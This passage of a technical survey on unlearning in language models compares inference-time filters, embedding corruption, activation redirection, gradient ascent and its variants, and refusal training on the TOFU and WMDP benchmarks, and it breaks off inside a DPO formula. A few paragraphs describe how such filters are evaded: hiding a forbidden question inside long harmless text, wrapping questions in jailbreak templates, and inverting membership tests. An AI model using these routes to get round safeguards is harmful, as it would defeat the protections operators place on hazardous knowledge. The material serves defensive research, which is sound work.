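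Thaker and colleagues compared this filter with a plain instruction to answer incorrectly if the query could help create a weapon. They also tested RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the weight-based method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP. RMU trains the model so that its activations, the vectors it computes between layers, move towards a fixed random direction on hazardous text but stay close to their original values on ordinary text. The table gives accuracy in per cent, where random guessing is expected to give 25, except for MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of 10.

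| | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | WMDP chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 7.33 |
| Prompting | 48.7 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 46.1 | 6.81 |
| Filtering | 47.5 | 37.4 | 35.3 | 56.6 | 6.48 |
| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 45.8 | 57.1 | 7.10 |

The filter suppressed slightly more hazardous knowledge than the instruction and lost 1.5 points on MMLU, while the instruction lost 12. RMU suppressed far more in biology and cybersecurity. Thaker and colleagues note that the filter beat RMU by 10 points in chemistry, but this comparison means little because Li and colleagues never trained RMU to forget chemistry.

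The filter compares more favourably with RMU on neighbouring subjects. RMU lowered accuracy on MMLU's virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing, and on computer security from 65% to 45%. With the filter, the scores were 48.2% and 64%. This difference is hard to see in the overall MMLU score because it averages over many unrelated subjects.

The fall in biology accuracy from 63.7% to 47.5% allows a rough estimate of how many hazardous questions the filter caught. If the model answered every flagged question wrongly, the filter flagged about a quarter of the biology questions. If the model guessed on them, the share was about two fifths. Both estimates assume that the flagged questions were as difficult as the rest, and both imply that the filter missed most of the biology questions.

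A trained classifier did better in biology, but only when it was trained on questions from the benchmark. When Thaker and colleagues trained it on WMDP's collection of scientific articles, it did no better than chance at recognising the test questions, perhaps because articles look so different from multiple-choice questions. They then trained it on half of the test questions. Accuracy on the other half fell to 31.7% in biology, close to RMU's result, but only to 39.8% in cybersecurity. They argue that this set-up is realistic because an operator could add real user queries to the training data, but it gave the classifier an advantage over RMU, which had no access to the test questions.

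The same problem affects Pan and Wang's results. Their filter flagged 96% of the biology questions on Qwen3-14B and wrongly refused 3.3% of MMLU questions, while a yes/no filter adapted from Thaker and colleagues flagged 47% and wrongly refused 28%. But Pan and Wang formed their topic clusters from 1,273 biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry items, and these counts match the sizes of WMDP's test sets. On Llama-3-8B, distance to these clusters alone, without any written rules, flagged 98.8% of the biology questions but also refused 5% of MMLU questions. Much of the filter's success may therefore come from processing the test questions in advance.

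### Embedding-corrupted prompts

A fixed refusal protects the information but differs from what a retrained model would say. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, replace the refusal with a damaged version of the question, hoping that the model will answer as if it had never learned the subject. Their method, ECO, works as follows:

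1. A small classifier estimates the probability that the prompt belongs to the forget set.
2. If the probability is below a threshold $\tau$, the model answers as usual.
3. If it reaches the threshold, the system converts the prompt's tokens into embeddings, corrupts these vectors and passes them to the unchanged model.

One version of ECO adds random noise to the first number in each vector, and another sets some of the numbers to zero. On TOFU, an additional small classifier locates the names in the question.

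The operator chooses the threshold on separate data to keep both missed forget questions and false alarms low. Liu and colleagues also tried conformal prediction, which uses the classifier's errors on such data to identify uncertain classifications. ECO then treats the uncertain prompts as part of the forget set, which catches more forget questions but causes more false alarms.

The strength of the corruption, $\sigma$, also needs care. Too little leaves the forgotten answer intact, and too much makes the model behave unlike a retrained one. Liu and colleagues measure the distance from the desired behaviour as

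$$d(\sigma) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|}\sum_{i}\left|m_i(\sigma)-\hat{v}_i\right|$$

where $m_i(\sigma)$ is the model's score on metric $i$ with corrupted prompts, $\hat{v}_i$ is an estimate of the retrained model's score, and $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of metrics. For a four-option test, the estimate can simply be 25% accuracy. ECO tries a slightly larger and a slightly smaller strength, and moves in the direction that reduces the distance:

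$$\sigma_{k+1}=\sigma_k-\eta\,\frac{d(\sigma_k+\mu)-d(\sigma_k-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ controls the size of the actual step. In an invented example, the current strength is 10 and the target accuracy is 25%. At strength 11 the model scores 31%, a distance of 0.06, and at strength 9 it scores 35%, a distance of 0.10. The estimated slope is (0.06 − 0.10) / 2 = −0.02. With $\eta = 50$, the new strength is 10 + 1 = 11. The procedure uses only the model's scores and doesn't require computing gradients through the model.

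Liu and colleagues tuned the noise strength on TOFU's 1% split with Llama-2-7B and reused it for the other splits and a second model. At the 10% split on Llama-2-7B, the noise version reached a forget quality of 0.58 and the zeroing version 0.97, both far above the threshold of 0.05. Model utility stayed at about 0.62, compared with 0.63 for the original model. The best NPO variant in their comparison scored 0.08 on forget quality and 0.50 on utility. An instruction that listed the forgotten names scored close to zero on forget quality.

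Utility held up because the classifier raised no false alarms on TOFU's retain questions. It had been trained on those questions, but it did not rely entirely on their exact wording. When people rewrote questions, it missed 1.5% of those they rephrased and 7.5% of those to which they added jailbreak-like text. Further training on synthetic variations reduced these rates to 0.5% and 1.75%.

The answers to flagged questions are often strange. The model invents a plausible name, "Rohan Miller", when asked for the author born in Kuwait City, but it replies that it is "just an award giver" when asked about another author's awards, and it returns nothing for one question. A user could easily notice that something is wrong. Neither of the two main TOFU scores penalises strange answers, because forget quality compares only truth ratios and model utility covers only questions outside the forget set.

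For WMDP, Liu and colleagues tuned the noise for the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model on 100 questions written by GPT-4. ECO reduced accuracy to 24.7% in biology, 26.5% in chemistry and 24.4% in cybersecurity, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 58.9%. The same noise strength produced similar results on models with up to 236 billion parameters. This is not very surprising, since the classifier does not depend on the main model and a badly damaged question should reduce any model's accuracy to about chance.

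An early version of the classifier also learned to rely on the line at the start of every test prompt that named its subject, and to ignore the question. Liu and colleagues, who credit Thaker and colleagues with discovering this, then removed the subject line from the training data, generated 3,000 new practice problems and trained another classifier. With only two chemistry questions in the training data, a classifier missed about 27% of the forget questions, or 13% with conformal prediction. A filter can therefore miss much of a hazardous field if its training examples cover that field poorly.

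Liu and colleagues also tested forgetting law while keeping jurisprudence. RMU lowered jurisprudence accuracy from 74.1% to 37%, and ECO left it at exactly 74.1%. But their error counts show that the classifier wrongly flagged 8 of 108 jurisprudence questions, which should have lowered accuracy by about four points if the model guessed on them. The two results may come from different versions of the classifier. ECO probably did much less damage than RMU here, but it is hard to believe that it did none.

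### Detectors that switch on a change inside the model

Newer methods use a detector to decide when to change the model's internal computation. O³, which did well in Pan and Wang's comparison of weight-based methods, trains small add-on sets of weights called adapters. According to Xu and colleagues, a detector checks each input and controls how strongly the adapters act. O³ needs no retain data, but how well it protects other knowledge depends on the detector. O³ is therefore partly a filter, though comparisons usually list it among the methods that change weights.

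Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, avoid training altogether. Their method, GUARD-IT, groups the forget set into clusters of similar texts and records the model's average activation for each cluster at an early layer. It removes the part that these averages share with the retain set, which leaves a direction associated with the forgotten material. When a question is similar enough to a cluster, GUARD-IT changes the activation $h$ to

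$$h' = (h-\alpha\hat{v})\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert}{\lVert h-\alpha\hat{v}\rVert}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the forget direction, scaled to the typical size of the activations, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The fraction restores the original length of the vector, so the step changes only its direction. Turani and colleagues do this because changes in length can disturb the later layers.

With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GUARD-IT reached a forget quality of 0.77 on TOFU's 1% split, but only 0.0014 on the 5% split, well below the threshold. Utility stayed within 0.01 of the original model's.

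Turani and colleagues also retested ECO on newer Llama models and found little forgetting. On a score where higher means less memorisation, ECO reached between 0.08 and 0.26, while GUARD-IT reached at least 0.53. This conflicts with the results of Liu and colleagues. The choice of score probably doesn't explain the conflict, because their zeroing version cut the probability of the correct forget answers from 0.99 to 0.10 at the 10% split. The corruption settings may matter more. In Liu and colleagues' ablation on Llama-2-7B, random noise of the same strength gave a forget quality of at most 0.008 at that split when they varied which numbers in the vectors it affected. ECO may need fresh tuning more often than they suggest.

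Another experiment kept GUARD-IT's detector but replaced the change in activations with an instruction to refuse. Forget quality at the 1% split fell from 0.77 to 0.003. Turani and colleagues say this shows the difference between a guardrail and effective unlearning, since the instruction leaves the probability of the correct answer largely unchanged. They are right about the probabilities, but the experiment is a poor test of an ordinary filter. The ROUGE-L score was still 0.80, so despite the instruction the model often gave the answer it was meant to forget. Thaker and colleagues' filter sends a fixed refusal, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

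### The knowledge that stays in the weights

The main objection to all these filters is that anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without them. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this for ECO, and Turani and colleagues acknowledge it for GUARD-IT, which they recommend only for models whose weights stay private.

Thaker and colleagues reply that the objection matters little for people who can use the model only through an API, the interface a company provides to a model it hosts. These users also have no retrained model to compare with, so a filter's failure on TOFU's forget quality test makes no difference to them.

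This reply does not cover a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge before first publishing a model. No old copy is in circulation yet, so changing the weights might still help, whereas a filter gives no protection once people download the weights. Pan and Wang answer that weight-based methods also tend to suppress knowledge that further training can recover. That is a good reason to doubt those methods, but it doesn't make a filter suitable for a public model.

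Even for a hosted model, the reply holds only if users do not attack the filter. Liu and colleagues warn that a classifier that checks only the beginning or end of a long prompt will miss a forbidden question surrounded by harmless text. Checking the prompt in overlapping pieces would fix this. GUARD-IT's detector recognised 86% of the forget questions as written and 74% when Turani and colleagues wrapped them in common jailbreak templates. Pan and Wang found that their filter remained stable under two similar attacks, but did not test an attacker who adapts to it.

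Suppression can also reveal what the operator wants to hide. Turani and colleagues ran five membership tests, and GUARD-IT lowered the success score of four of them from nearly 1 to about 0.25, where 0.5 is guessing. The scores fell below 0.5 because GUARD-IT had made the forgotten texts less likely than texts the model had never seen. An attacker who reverses the test's verdicts would therefore score about 0.75. These attacks require information about the model's probabilities, so an operator who returns only text is less exposed to them.

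The operator must also protect the filter's data. A keyword filter needs a list of the people who asked to be forgotten. GUARD-IT stores vectors derived from the forget set, and Turani and colleagues say these need protection too.

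## Gradient ascent, gradient difference and KL minimisation

Unlike prompts and filters, gradient ascent changes the model's weights. Gradient difference and KL minimisation build on it by adding a term that protects other knowledge.

### The ascent loss

For an answer $a$ to a question $q$, the training loss is

$$\ell(q,a;\theta) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p_\theta(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$$

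where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(a_i\mid q,a_{<i})$ is the probability that the model gives to the next correct token. Ordinary training lowers this loss. Gradient ascent raises its average over the forget set, $L_f(\theta)$, by repeating the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_f(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_f$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta$ scales the step. Most papers write gradient ascent as minimising $-L_f$.

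Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, used gradient ascent to stop the open GPT-Neo models from reproducing their pretraining data. They believed they were the first to make a language model unlearn specific sequences of tokens. In each run, they applied ascent to 32 passages at once, each 200 tokens long and taken from a public collection of text that is fairly easy to extract from such models.

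Unlearning stopped when the model could recite the passages no better than text it had never seen, as measured by two scores. The first is the share of next tokens that the model predicts correctly. For the second, the model is prompted with openings of different lengths, and the score measures how many ten-token sequences in its continuations match the rest of the passage. The thresholds were the average scores on 10,000 unseen passages. The 2.7-billion-parameter model, for example, predicted 93% of the tokens correctly before unlearning and had to fall below 34%.

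| GPT-Neo size | Passes over the forget set | Accuracy on nine benchmarks, before → after | Dialogue score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 17.2 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 |
| 1.3 billion | 13.8 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 10.8 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 |

Larger models needed fewer passes and were damaged less. Benchmark accuracy does not always reveal the damage. In the middle row, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept its accuracy but lost a quarter of its dialogue score, which depends on the text it writes.

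The damage depended heavily on how much text was forgotten at once and what kind it was. Forgetting 128 passages at once damaged models of every size, but forgetting them in four successive groups of 32 did almost no harm. After ten epochs on eight passages, the 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 0.4 points of benchmark accuracy when the passages were company emails and 4.5 points when they came from patents.

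### Why the push grows as the answer disappears

Suppose a model chooses between one right and one wrong answer. It gives them scores, called logits, $z_R$ and $z_W$, and converts these into a probability for the right answer:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_R}}{e^{z_R}+e^{z_W}}$$

The loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to the right answer's logit is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z_R} = -(1-p)$$

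Gradient ascent lowers the right answer's logit in proportion to $1-p$ and raises the wrong answer's logit by the same amount.

| Probability of the right answer | Loss | Downward push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

When the model is 99% sure of the answer, gradient ascent hardly affects it. The updates are about a hundred times stronger once the model gives the answer almost no probability. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the opposite sign, so its updates shrink as the model becomes certain, which gives it a natural stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

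If each step moved the two logits by exactly the size of the push, the probability would take a little over 50 steps to fall from 99% to 50%, then only three or four more to reach 1%. After that, the gap between the logits would keep widening by almost 2 per step, without end, because the loss has no maximum. As *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) explains, the model can always raise the loss further by lowering the right token's logit or raising the others.

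A real model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but the derivative is nearly the same. Cha, Cho and colleagues show in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) that ascent lowers the right token's logit by $1-p$ and raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. They object that this spreads the update over the whole vocabulary instead of promoting one sensible replacement. The objection seems less serious than the missing limit, because most of the increase goes to tokens that the model already considered likely.

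The growing push also causes problems when the forget set contains several examples. If the model assigns one answer a probability of $p = 0.01$ and another $p = 0.99$, the first contributes 99 times as much push as the second. Most of the update then goes to the answer that is already nearly forgotten.

The weights of a real model don't accelerate quite as sharply. AdamW, the optimiser in the TOFU experiments, scales each step according to the size of recent gradients, which keeps the steps similar in size but doesn't stop them. For logistic regression, a much simpler model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of ascent steps, assuming the forget examples have little in common.

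Researchers often justify gradient ascent as a way to reverse the original training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj et al., 2026) rejects this and argues that ascent follows a new path that leaves much of the model's internal representation intact. Retracing the original path would require the gradients at each set of weights the model passed through in training, whereas ascent computes its gradients starting from the finished model.

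### Collapse and early stopping

On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent soon reduced model utility to zero and turned the output into gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, presumably because the truth ratios approached the retrained model's and then moved past them.

Collapse affects unrelated text because the forget answers are mostly ordinary language. One TOFU answer reads "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction." Only the last two words contain the fact, but ascent also lowers the probability of "writes", "in" and "the" in this sentence, and the same weights produce those words everywhere else. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) likewise attributes the method's weaknesses mainly to its failure to account for the dependence between forget and retain data.

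The usual remedy is early stopping, in which the developer saves copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and keeps one from before the collapse. Jang and colleagues' thresholds are an early example. On TOFU's 1% split, Zhang and colleagues found that forget quality peaked at the sixth gradient step and then declined sharply, both for ascent alone and for ascent with a retain loss. They found no clear pattern in the best stopping time, so a developer can't assume the same number of steps will work for another forget set.

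The stopping rule must also use a score that developers can compute in practice. Jang and colleagues' rule requires only unseen text, but stopping at the highest forget quality requires the retrained model, and a developer who has that model doesn't need unlearning.

Some researchers no longer treat plain ascent as a serious competitor. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) leaves it out of a comparison of 14 methods because its utility was 0.000 at the checkpoint chosen for evaluation, and calls it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method". That description is fair for ascent without a stopping rule, but Jang and colleagues' results with larger models show that a short run on a small forget set can do little damage.

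### Adding a retain term

Gradient difference combines ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{GD} = -L_f(\theta) + \alpha L_r(\theta)$$

The first term is low when the model predicts the forget answers badly. The second, $L_r$, is the average training loss on the retain set, so it is low when the model predicts the retain answers well. The weight $\alpha$ scales the second term. Maini and colleagues weight both terms equally and draw one random retain example for every forget example, so that the amount of computation depends only on the size of the forget set.

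KL minimisation keeps the first term and replaces the second:

$$\mathcal{L}_{KL} = -L_f(\theta) + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{v} p_0(v\mid c_j)\log\frac{p_0(v\mid c_j)}{p_\theta(v\mid c_j)}$$

Here $c_j$ is the text before the $j$-th of $N$ positions in the retain set, $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary, and $p_0$ is the frozen copy's prediction. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the model's prediction matches the frozen copy's, and large when the model gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the frozen copy.

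The two retain terms have different targets. Suppose the frozen copy gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the retain set contains the first one. Gradient difference raises that token's probability towards 1. KL minimisation penalises changes to any of the three probabilities, so its retain term has zero gradient until they change. Gradient difference can therefore improve the model's retain answers beyond their original level, while KL minimisation preserves the original model's uncertainty and its mistakes.

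A toy calculation shows what the weight does. Take one forget question and one retain question, each with a right and a wrong answer. Suppose they share some weights, so that any update to one answer's logit gap has a fifth of that effect on the other's. Once the forgotten answer is nearly gone, ascent pushes its gap down with a strength of about 1, and so pushes the retained answer's gap down with about 0.2. Under gradient difference, the retain term pushes the retained answer back up with a strength of $\alpha(1-p_r)$, where $p_r$ is its probability. The two forces balance when

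$$\alpha(1-p_r) = 0.2$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the retained answer's probability settles at 0.80, and with $\alpha = 5$ at 0.96. The forgotten answer's probability keeps falling towards zero because, for any $\alpha$, the retain term pushes it up through the shared weights by only a fifth of 0.2, or 0.04, against a downward push of about 1.

The retain term thus limits the damage to the retained answer without stopping the ascent that causes it. But if an answer outside the retain set shares weights with the forget set and not with the retain examples, every further step lowers its probability and no term raises it again. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* describes gradient difference similarly, as the same forget force held at the edge of a cliff by the retain term. Cha and colleagues also conclude that the added term does not fundamentally solve the problem, because performance still declined as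 they continued unlearning.

In the same toy calculation, KL minimisation with $\alpha = 1$ leaves the retained answer's probability 0.2 below its original value. A probability of 0.99 falls to 0.79, almost the same as under gradient difference, and a probability of 0.70 falls to 0.50, whereas gradient difference raises it to 0.80.

TOFU's original model has nearly memorised the retain answers, so gradient difference and KL minimisation should behave alike on this benchmark. Some results support this. On one TOFU split, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports retain-set ROUGE scores of 82 for gradient difference and 85 for KL minimisation, and forget-set scores of 42 and 46. In other experiments, however, KL minimisation behaves almost exactly like plain gradient ascent.

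### The TOFU results from 2024

Maini and colleagues ran all three methods on Llama-2-7B and on Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft. They used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and five passes over the forget set, in batches of 32. They had also tried lower rates and found that $10^{-6}$ barely changed the weights.

On the 1% split, utility stayed nearly constant, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 on Llama or 0.001 on Phi, so the unlearned models were still easy to tell from the retrained one. Training lasted only about six updates (five passes over 40 questions), but doubling the number of passes on Phi still left every method below the 0.05 threshold.

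On the 5% split, with about 31 updates, several final checkpoints, including some from gradient ascent, reached high forget quality, but their utility was too low for them to be usable. The 10% split, with about 63 updates, showed the same conflict between forget quality and utility. Some models wrote gibberish after only two passes, even with a retain term. When asked about one author's next projects, a Llama model unlearned with KL minimisation wrote a few plausible words and then repeated "running".

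Gradient difference did better than plain ascent overall, but it was unstable. Utility first dropped sharply while forget quality rose, then recovered while forget quality declined. Maini and colleagues attribute this to competition between the two losses. On the 5% split with Llama, gradient difference hurt answers about the retained fictitious authors most, those about real authors less, and those about general world facts hardly at all. One would expect this order if damage spreads through shared weights.

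Zhang and colleagues later tested these methods on the chat version of Llama-2-7B, using five random seeds and ten epochs, and chose each method's best checkpoint by forget quality. Some of the older methods scored above 0.05 on the 1% split. Gradient ascent stayed below 0.05 on the 5% split, although Maini and colleagues had found ascent checkpoints close to the retrained model. Averaging over seeds may explain the difference, since a method that comes close to the retrained model for only a few steps will score well in one run and badly in another.

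### Later results with the same methods

*Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests the three methods on the 1% split with three models. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* covers the two larger splits on Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives forget quality, then model utility.

| Experiment | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | KL minimisation |
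|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, 1%, Llama-2-7B | 0.007 / 0.60 | 0.007 / 0.60 | 0.003 / 0.60 |
| Pang and colleagues, 1%, OPT-2.7B | 0.054 / 0.49 | 0.097 / 0.48 | 0.014 / 0.48 |
| Pang and colleagues, 1%, Phi-1.5 | 0.054 / 0.51 | 0.029 / 0.51 | 0.054 / 0.51 |
| *Gauss-Newton Unlearning*, 5%, Llama-2-7B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.44 | 0.012 / 0.40 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ / 0.43 |
| *Gauss-Newton Unlearning*, 10%, Llama-2-7B | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.63 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ / 0.07 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁶ / 0.63 |

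The differences on the 1% split are smaller than they look. With 40 questions on each side, the largest gap between the two cumulative curves can change only in steps of 1/40. The values 0.054 and 0.029 correspond to gaps of 12/40 and 13/40, and 0.007 and 0.003 to gaps of 15/40 and 16/40. Gradient ascent and gradient difference are thus one question apart on Phi, as are gradient ascent and KL minimisation on Llama. On Phi, that one-question difference puts one method above the 0.05 threshold and the other below it.

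For the last two rows, the paper selected the checkpoint with the largest product of forget quality and utility. On the 10% split, this rule selected gradient ascent and KL checkpoints that kept their utility but had forgotten little. They still reproduced about 60% of the reference answers' wording on the forget set, compared with 41% for the retrained model. The gradient difference checkpoint reproduced only 7% but had almost no utility left. These rows illustrate a warning from Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, that a single checkpoint shows only one point of a method's trade-off.

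KL minimisation stayed close to plain ascent in both rows, although the toy calculation suggests that it should resemble gradient difference. This may be partly because TOFU's KL term averages over question tokens as well as answer tokens, which weakens the protection for each answer token. This dilution seems too small to explain the whole difference.

Gradient difference looks much stronger after tuning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tries retain weights from 0.5 to 10, whereas plain ascent has only its learning rate and schedule to tune. When Dorna and colleagues tuned several methods on TOFU and ranked them by memorisation and utility alone, gradient difference came first with a combined score of 0.87, based on 0.97 for removing memorised answers and 0.79 for utility. NPO's combined score was 0.69.

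Tuned gradient difference had a privacy score, which compares the model with the retrained one, of only 0.003. Dorna and colleagues explain that gradient difference easily forgets too much, and neither of the two scores in the ranking penalises this. The tuned method can therefore suppress answers very well but still fail as a removal method.

### Bounded and smoothed versions of ascent

Several repairs keep the idea of lowering the right answer's probability but remove the endless push. NPO, which the next section explains, is the best known of these. Cha and colleagues propose the inverted hinge loss,

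$$\mathcal{L}_{IHL} = 1 + p(x_t) - \max_{v\neq x_t} p(v)$$

where $x_t$ is the token to forget. The loss is low when the model prefers some other token, and it can't fall below 0. In the case of two answers it equals $2p$, and the push on the right answer's logit is $2p(1-p)$. This is about 0.02 at a probability of 0.99, 0.5 at 0.50 and again about 0.02 at 0.01. The push fades once the model has forgotten the answer.

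The fading can slow unlearning. When Cha and colleagues trained only adapters and left the original weights unchanged, the loss needed many steps, so they had to start the adapters from the weights that matter most for the forget set. Gradient difference with ordinary adapters did worse. It did not forget enough within 20 passes, and longer or faster training damaged the model's other abilities.

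*BLADE* (2026) uses a different bounded quantity, the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. Training raises the entropy on the forget set to a fixed fraction of its maximum, where the gradient is exactly zero. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) avoids ascent and builds its method on ordinary training, whose loss cannot fall below zero.

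A bounded loss still needs a sensible target, which *H2DF* (Yao, 2026) estimates from comparable text outside the model's training data. In an illustrative example, a memorised answer starts with a loss of 0.4 (a typical token probability of 0.67), while similar unseen answers have losses between 1.4 and 2.2 (probabilities of 0.25 and 0.11). The method pushes the loss up almost as hard as gradient ascent until it reaches this range, where the push fades. An optional second term pulls the loss back down if it rises too far.

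Yao compared the methods on TOFU's 5% split, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model and three random seeds. Losses on both sets began at about 1.00.

| | Forget loss (higher is better) | Retain loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.60 ± 0.20 | 1.30 ± 0.19 |
| Gradient difference | 1.50 ± 0.04 | 1.16 ± 0.05 |
| H2DF | 1.53 ± 0.05 | 1.17 ± 0.05 |

H2DF matched gradient difference while using retain data only at every tenth step, and both varied much less between seeds than plain ascent. But the experiment is a mild test, because Yao's original model, with a loss of 1.00 (a typical token probability of 0.37), had memorised the answers far less thoroughly than the Llama model in the TOFU paper.

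Yao's experiments on news articles show that a target band does not replace early stopping. At step 40, 30% of the forget examples were above the band, and by step 50, 56% were. Without the second term, the share rose from 47% to nearly 80% over the same steps. An example's own updates can stop while updates for other examples keep raising its loss through the shared weights. With another random seed, 93% of the examples were still below the band at step 50.

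Pang and colleagues instead mix ascent with training on safe examples. Their smoothed gradient ascent pairs each forget example with $K-1$ safe examples. For TOFU, these are the most similar retain questions, or refusals if none is similar enough. A smoothing rate $r$ sets the weights, and a negative weight means ascent. With $K = 4$ and $r = -4$, for instance, the forget example has weight −4 and each of the three safe examples has weight +1.

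At negative rates, this is close to gradient difference with carefully chosen retain examples. The forget term still has no limit. The benefits depended on the model. Forget quality rose from 0.054 to 0.40 on OPT-2.7B at the best rate, with slightly lower utility, and from 0.054 to 0.097 on Phi-1.5. On Llama-2-7B, none of the rates improved on plain ascent's 0.007, and utility rose by less than 0.01. Since Pang and colleagues report nine rates for their method and one setting for ascent, part of the gain may come from trying more settings.

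*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* keeps the unbounded loss on TOFU but takes only one step, in a better direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L_f(\theta)$$

The matrix $G$ estimates how much each change to the weights would alter the model's predictions on the retain set. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the step in directions that would change those predictions a lot and lengthens it in directions that would barely change them. The small constant $\lambda$ keeps the inverse stable. The exact matrix would be far too large for a language model, so the method, called K-FADE, approximates it separately for each layer.

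K-FADE reached a forget quality of 0.87 on the 5% split and 0.85 on the 10% split, both with a utility of 0.57, compared with about 0.60 for the retrained models. These results are far better than any for ordinary ascent in the table above, although the paper reports a search over step sizes only for K-FADE. The more accurate of K-FADE's two approximations took about as long to compute as retraining on TOFU, but the less accurate one was faster and worked nearly as well.

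High forget quality did not guarantee readable answers. When asked what genre Hina Ameen, an author in the forget set, writes in, the K-FADE model from the 5% split repeated variations of her name, while the retrained model answered "horror" in a normal sentence. On WMDP, K-FADE lowered biology accuracy from 64% to 30%, but 200 steps of further training on related biology papers restored nearly all of the lost accuracy.

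## Refusal training, DPO and NPO

Gradient ascent makes the forgotten answer less likely but doesn't supply a replacement, and its gradient doesn't shrink as training succeeds. Refusal training supplies a replacement answer. DPO also supplies one, and its gradient shrinks as training succeeds. NPO's gradient shrinks too, but NPO doesn't supply a replacement.

### Refusal training

The method that Maini and colleagues call "preference optimization" is ordinary training on new answers. They pair each forget question with one of 100 versions of "I do not know the answer" and add the usual retain loss:

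$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refusal}} = L_{\text{idk}}(\theta) + L_r(\theta)$$

The first term is the average training loss on the forget questions with their new answers. For the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, training makes a refusal more likely, while the retain examples keep the answers about other authors correct. Despite the name, this loss is not DPO. Other papers call the method IDK, or IDK+RT to indicate the retain term.

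Both terms have a minimum, so refusal training does not push the model without limit as gradient ascent does. But neither term makes the true answer less likely than a wrong one. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, tested refusal training on TOFU's 5% split with the chat version of Llama-2-7B. The average truth ratio on the forget set rose only from 0.49 to 0.55, compared with 0.66 for the retrained model, and forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The model had learned to refuse, but the right answer was still more likely than the wrong ones, by almost as much as before.

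The refusals also spread to other questions. In the same experiment, ROUGE on the retained fictitious authors fell from 0.98 to 0.55, while the length-adjusted probability of the right answers fell only from 0.99 to 0.86. Both can happen if the model refuses questions it could still answer. Suppose the first token of a 20-token answer drops to a probability of 5%, because the model now usually begins with "I", and the other 19 tokens keep a probability of 1. The length-adjusted probability is then $0.05^{1/20}$, or about 0.86, although the model almost never gives the answer. This is only an illustration, since the real averages combine many questions, but it shows how the probability score can stay high when the model refuses.

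ROUGE on real authors fell too, from 0.93 to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained with refusals answer "I don't know" even to common-sense questions, which they call excessive ignorance. This mistake is easy to make on TOFU because the forget and retain questions have the same form and differ mainly in the author's name. Maini and colleagues' runs were unstable in the same way as runs with gradient difference.

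For models that write out their reasoning before answering, refusal training must also specify what the reasoning should contain. Yoon, Jeung and No (2025), in *R-TOFU*, added reasoning to TOFU's answers, fine-tuned a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters on the result, and tried three kinds of refusal. The first replaces only the final answer, the second skips the reasoning and refuses at once, and the third trains the model on coherent reasoning that reaches no conclusion. The third gave the best balance of forgetting and utility. However, Yoon and colleagues found that unlearned models could still reveal forgotten content when the tester forced them to skip or shorten their reasoning.

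### DPO with a refusal as the preferred answer

Developers normally use DPO to train a model on pairs of answers that people have ranked. For unlearning, the preferred answer is a refusal, $a_{\text{idk}}$, and the rejected answer is the true one, $a$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a_{\text{idk}}\mid q)}{p_0(a_{\text{idk}}\mid q)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(a\mid q)}{p_0(a\mid q)}\right)$$

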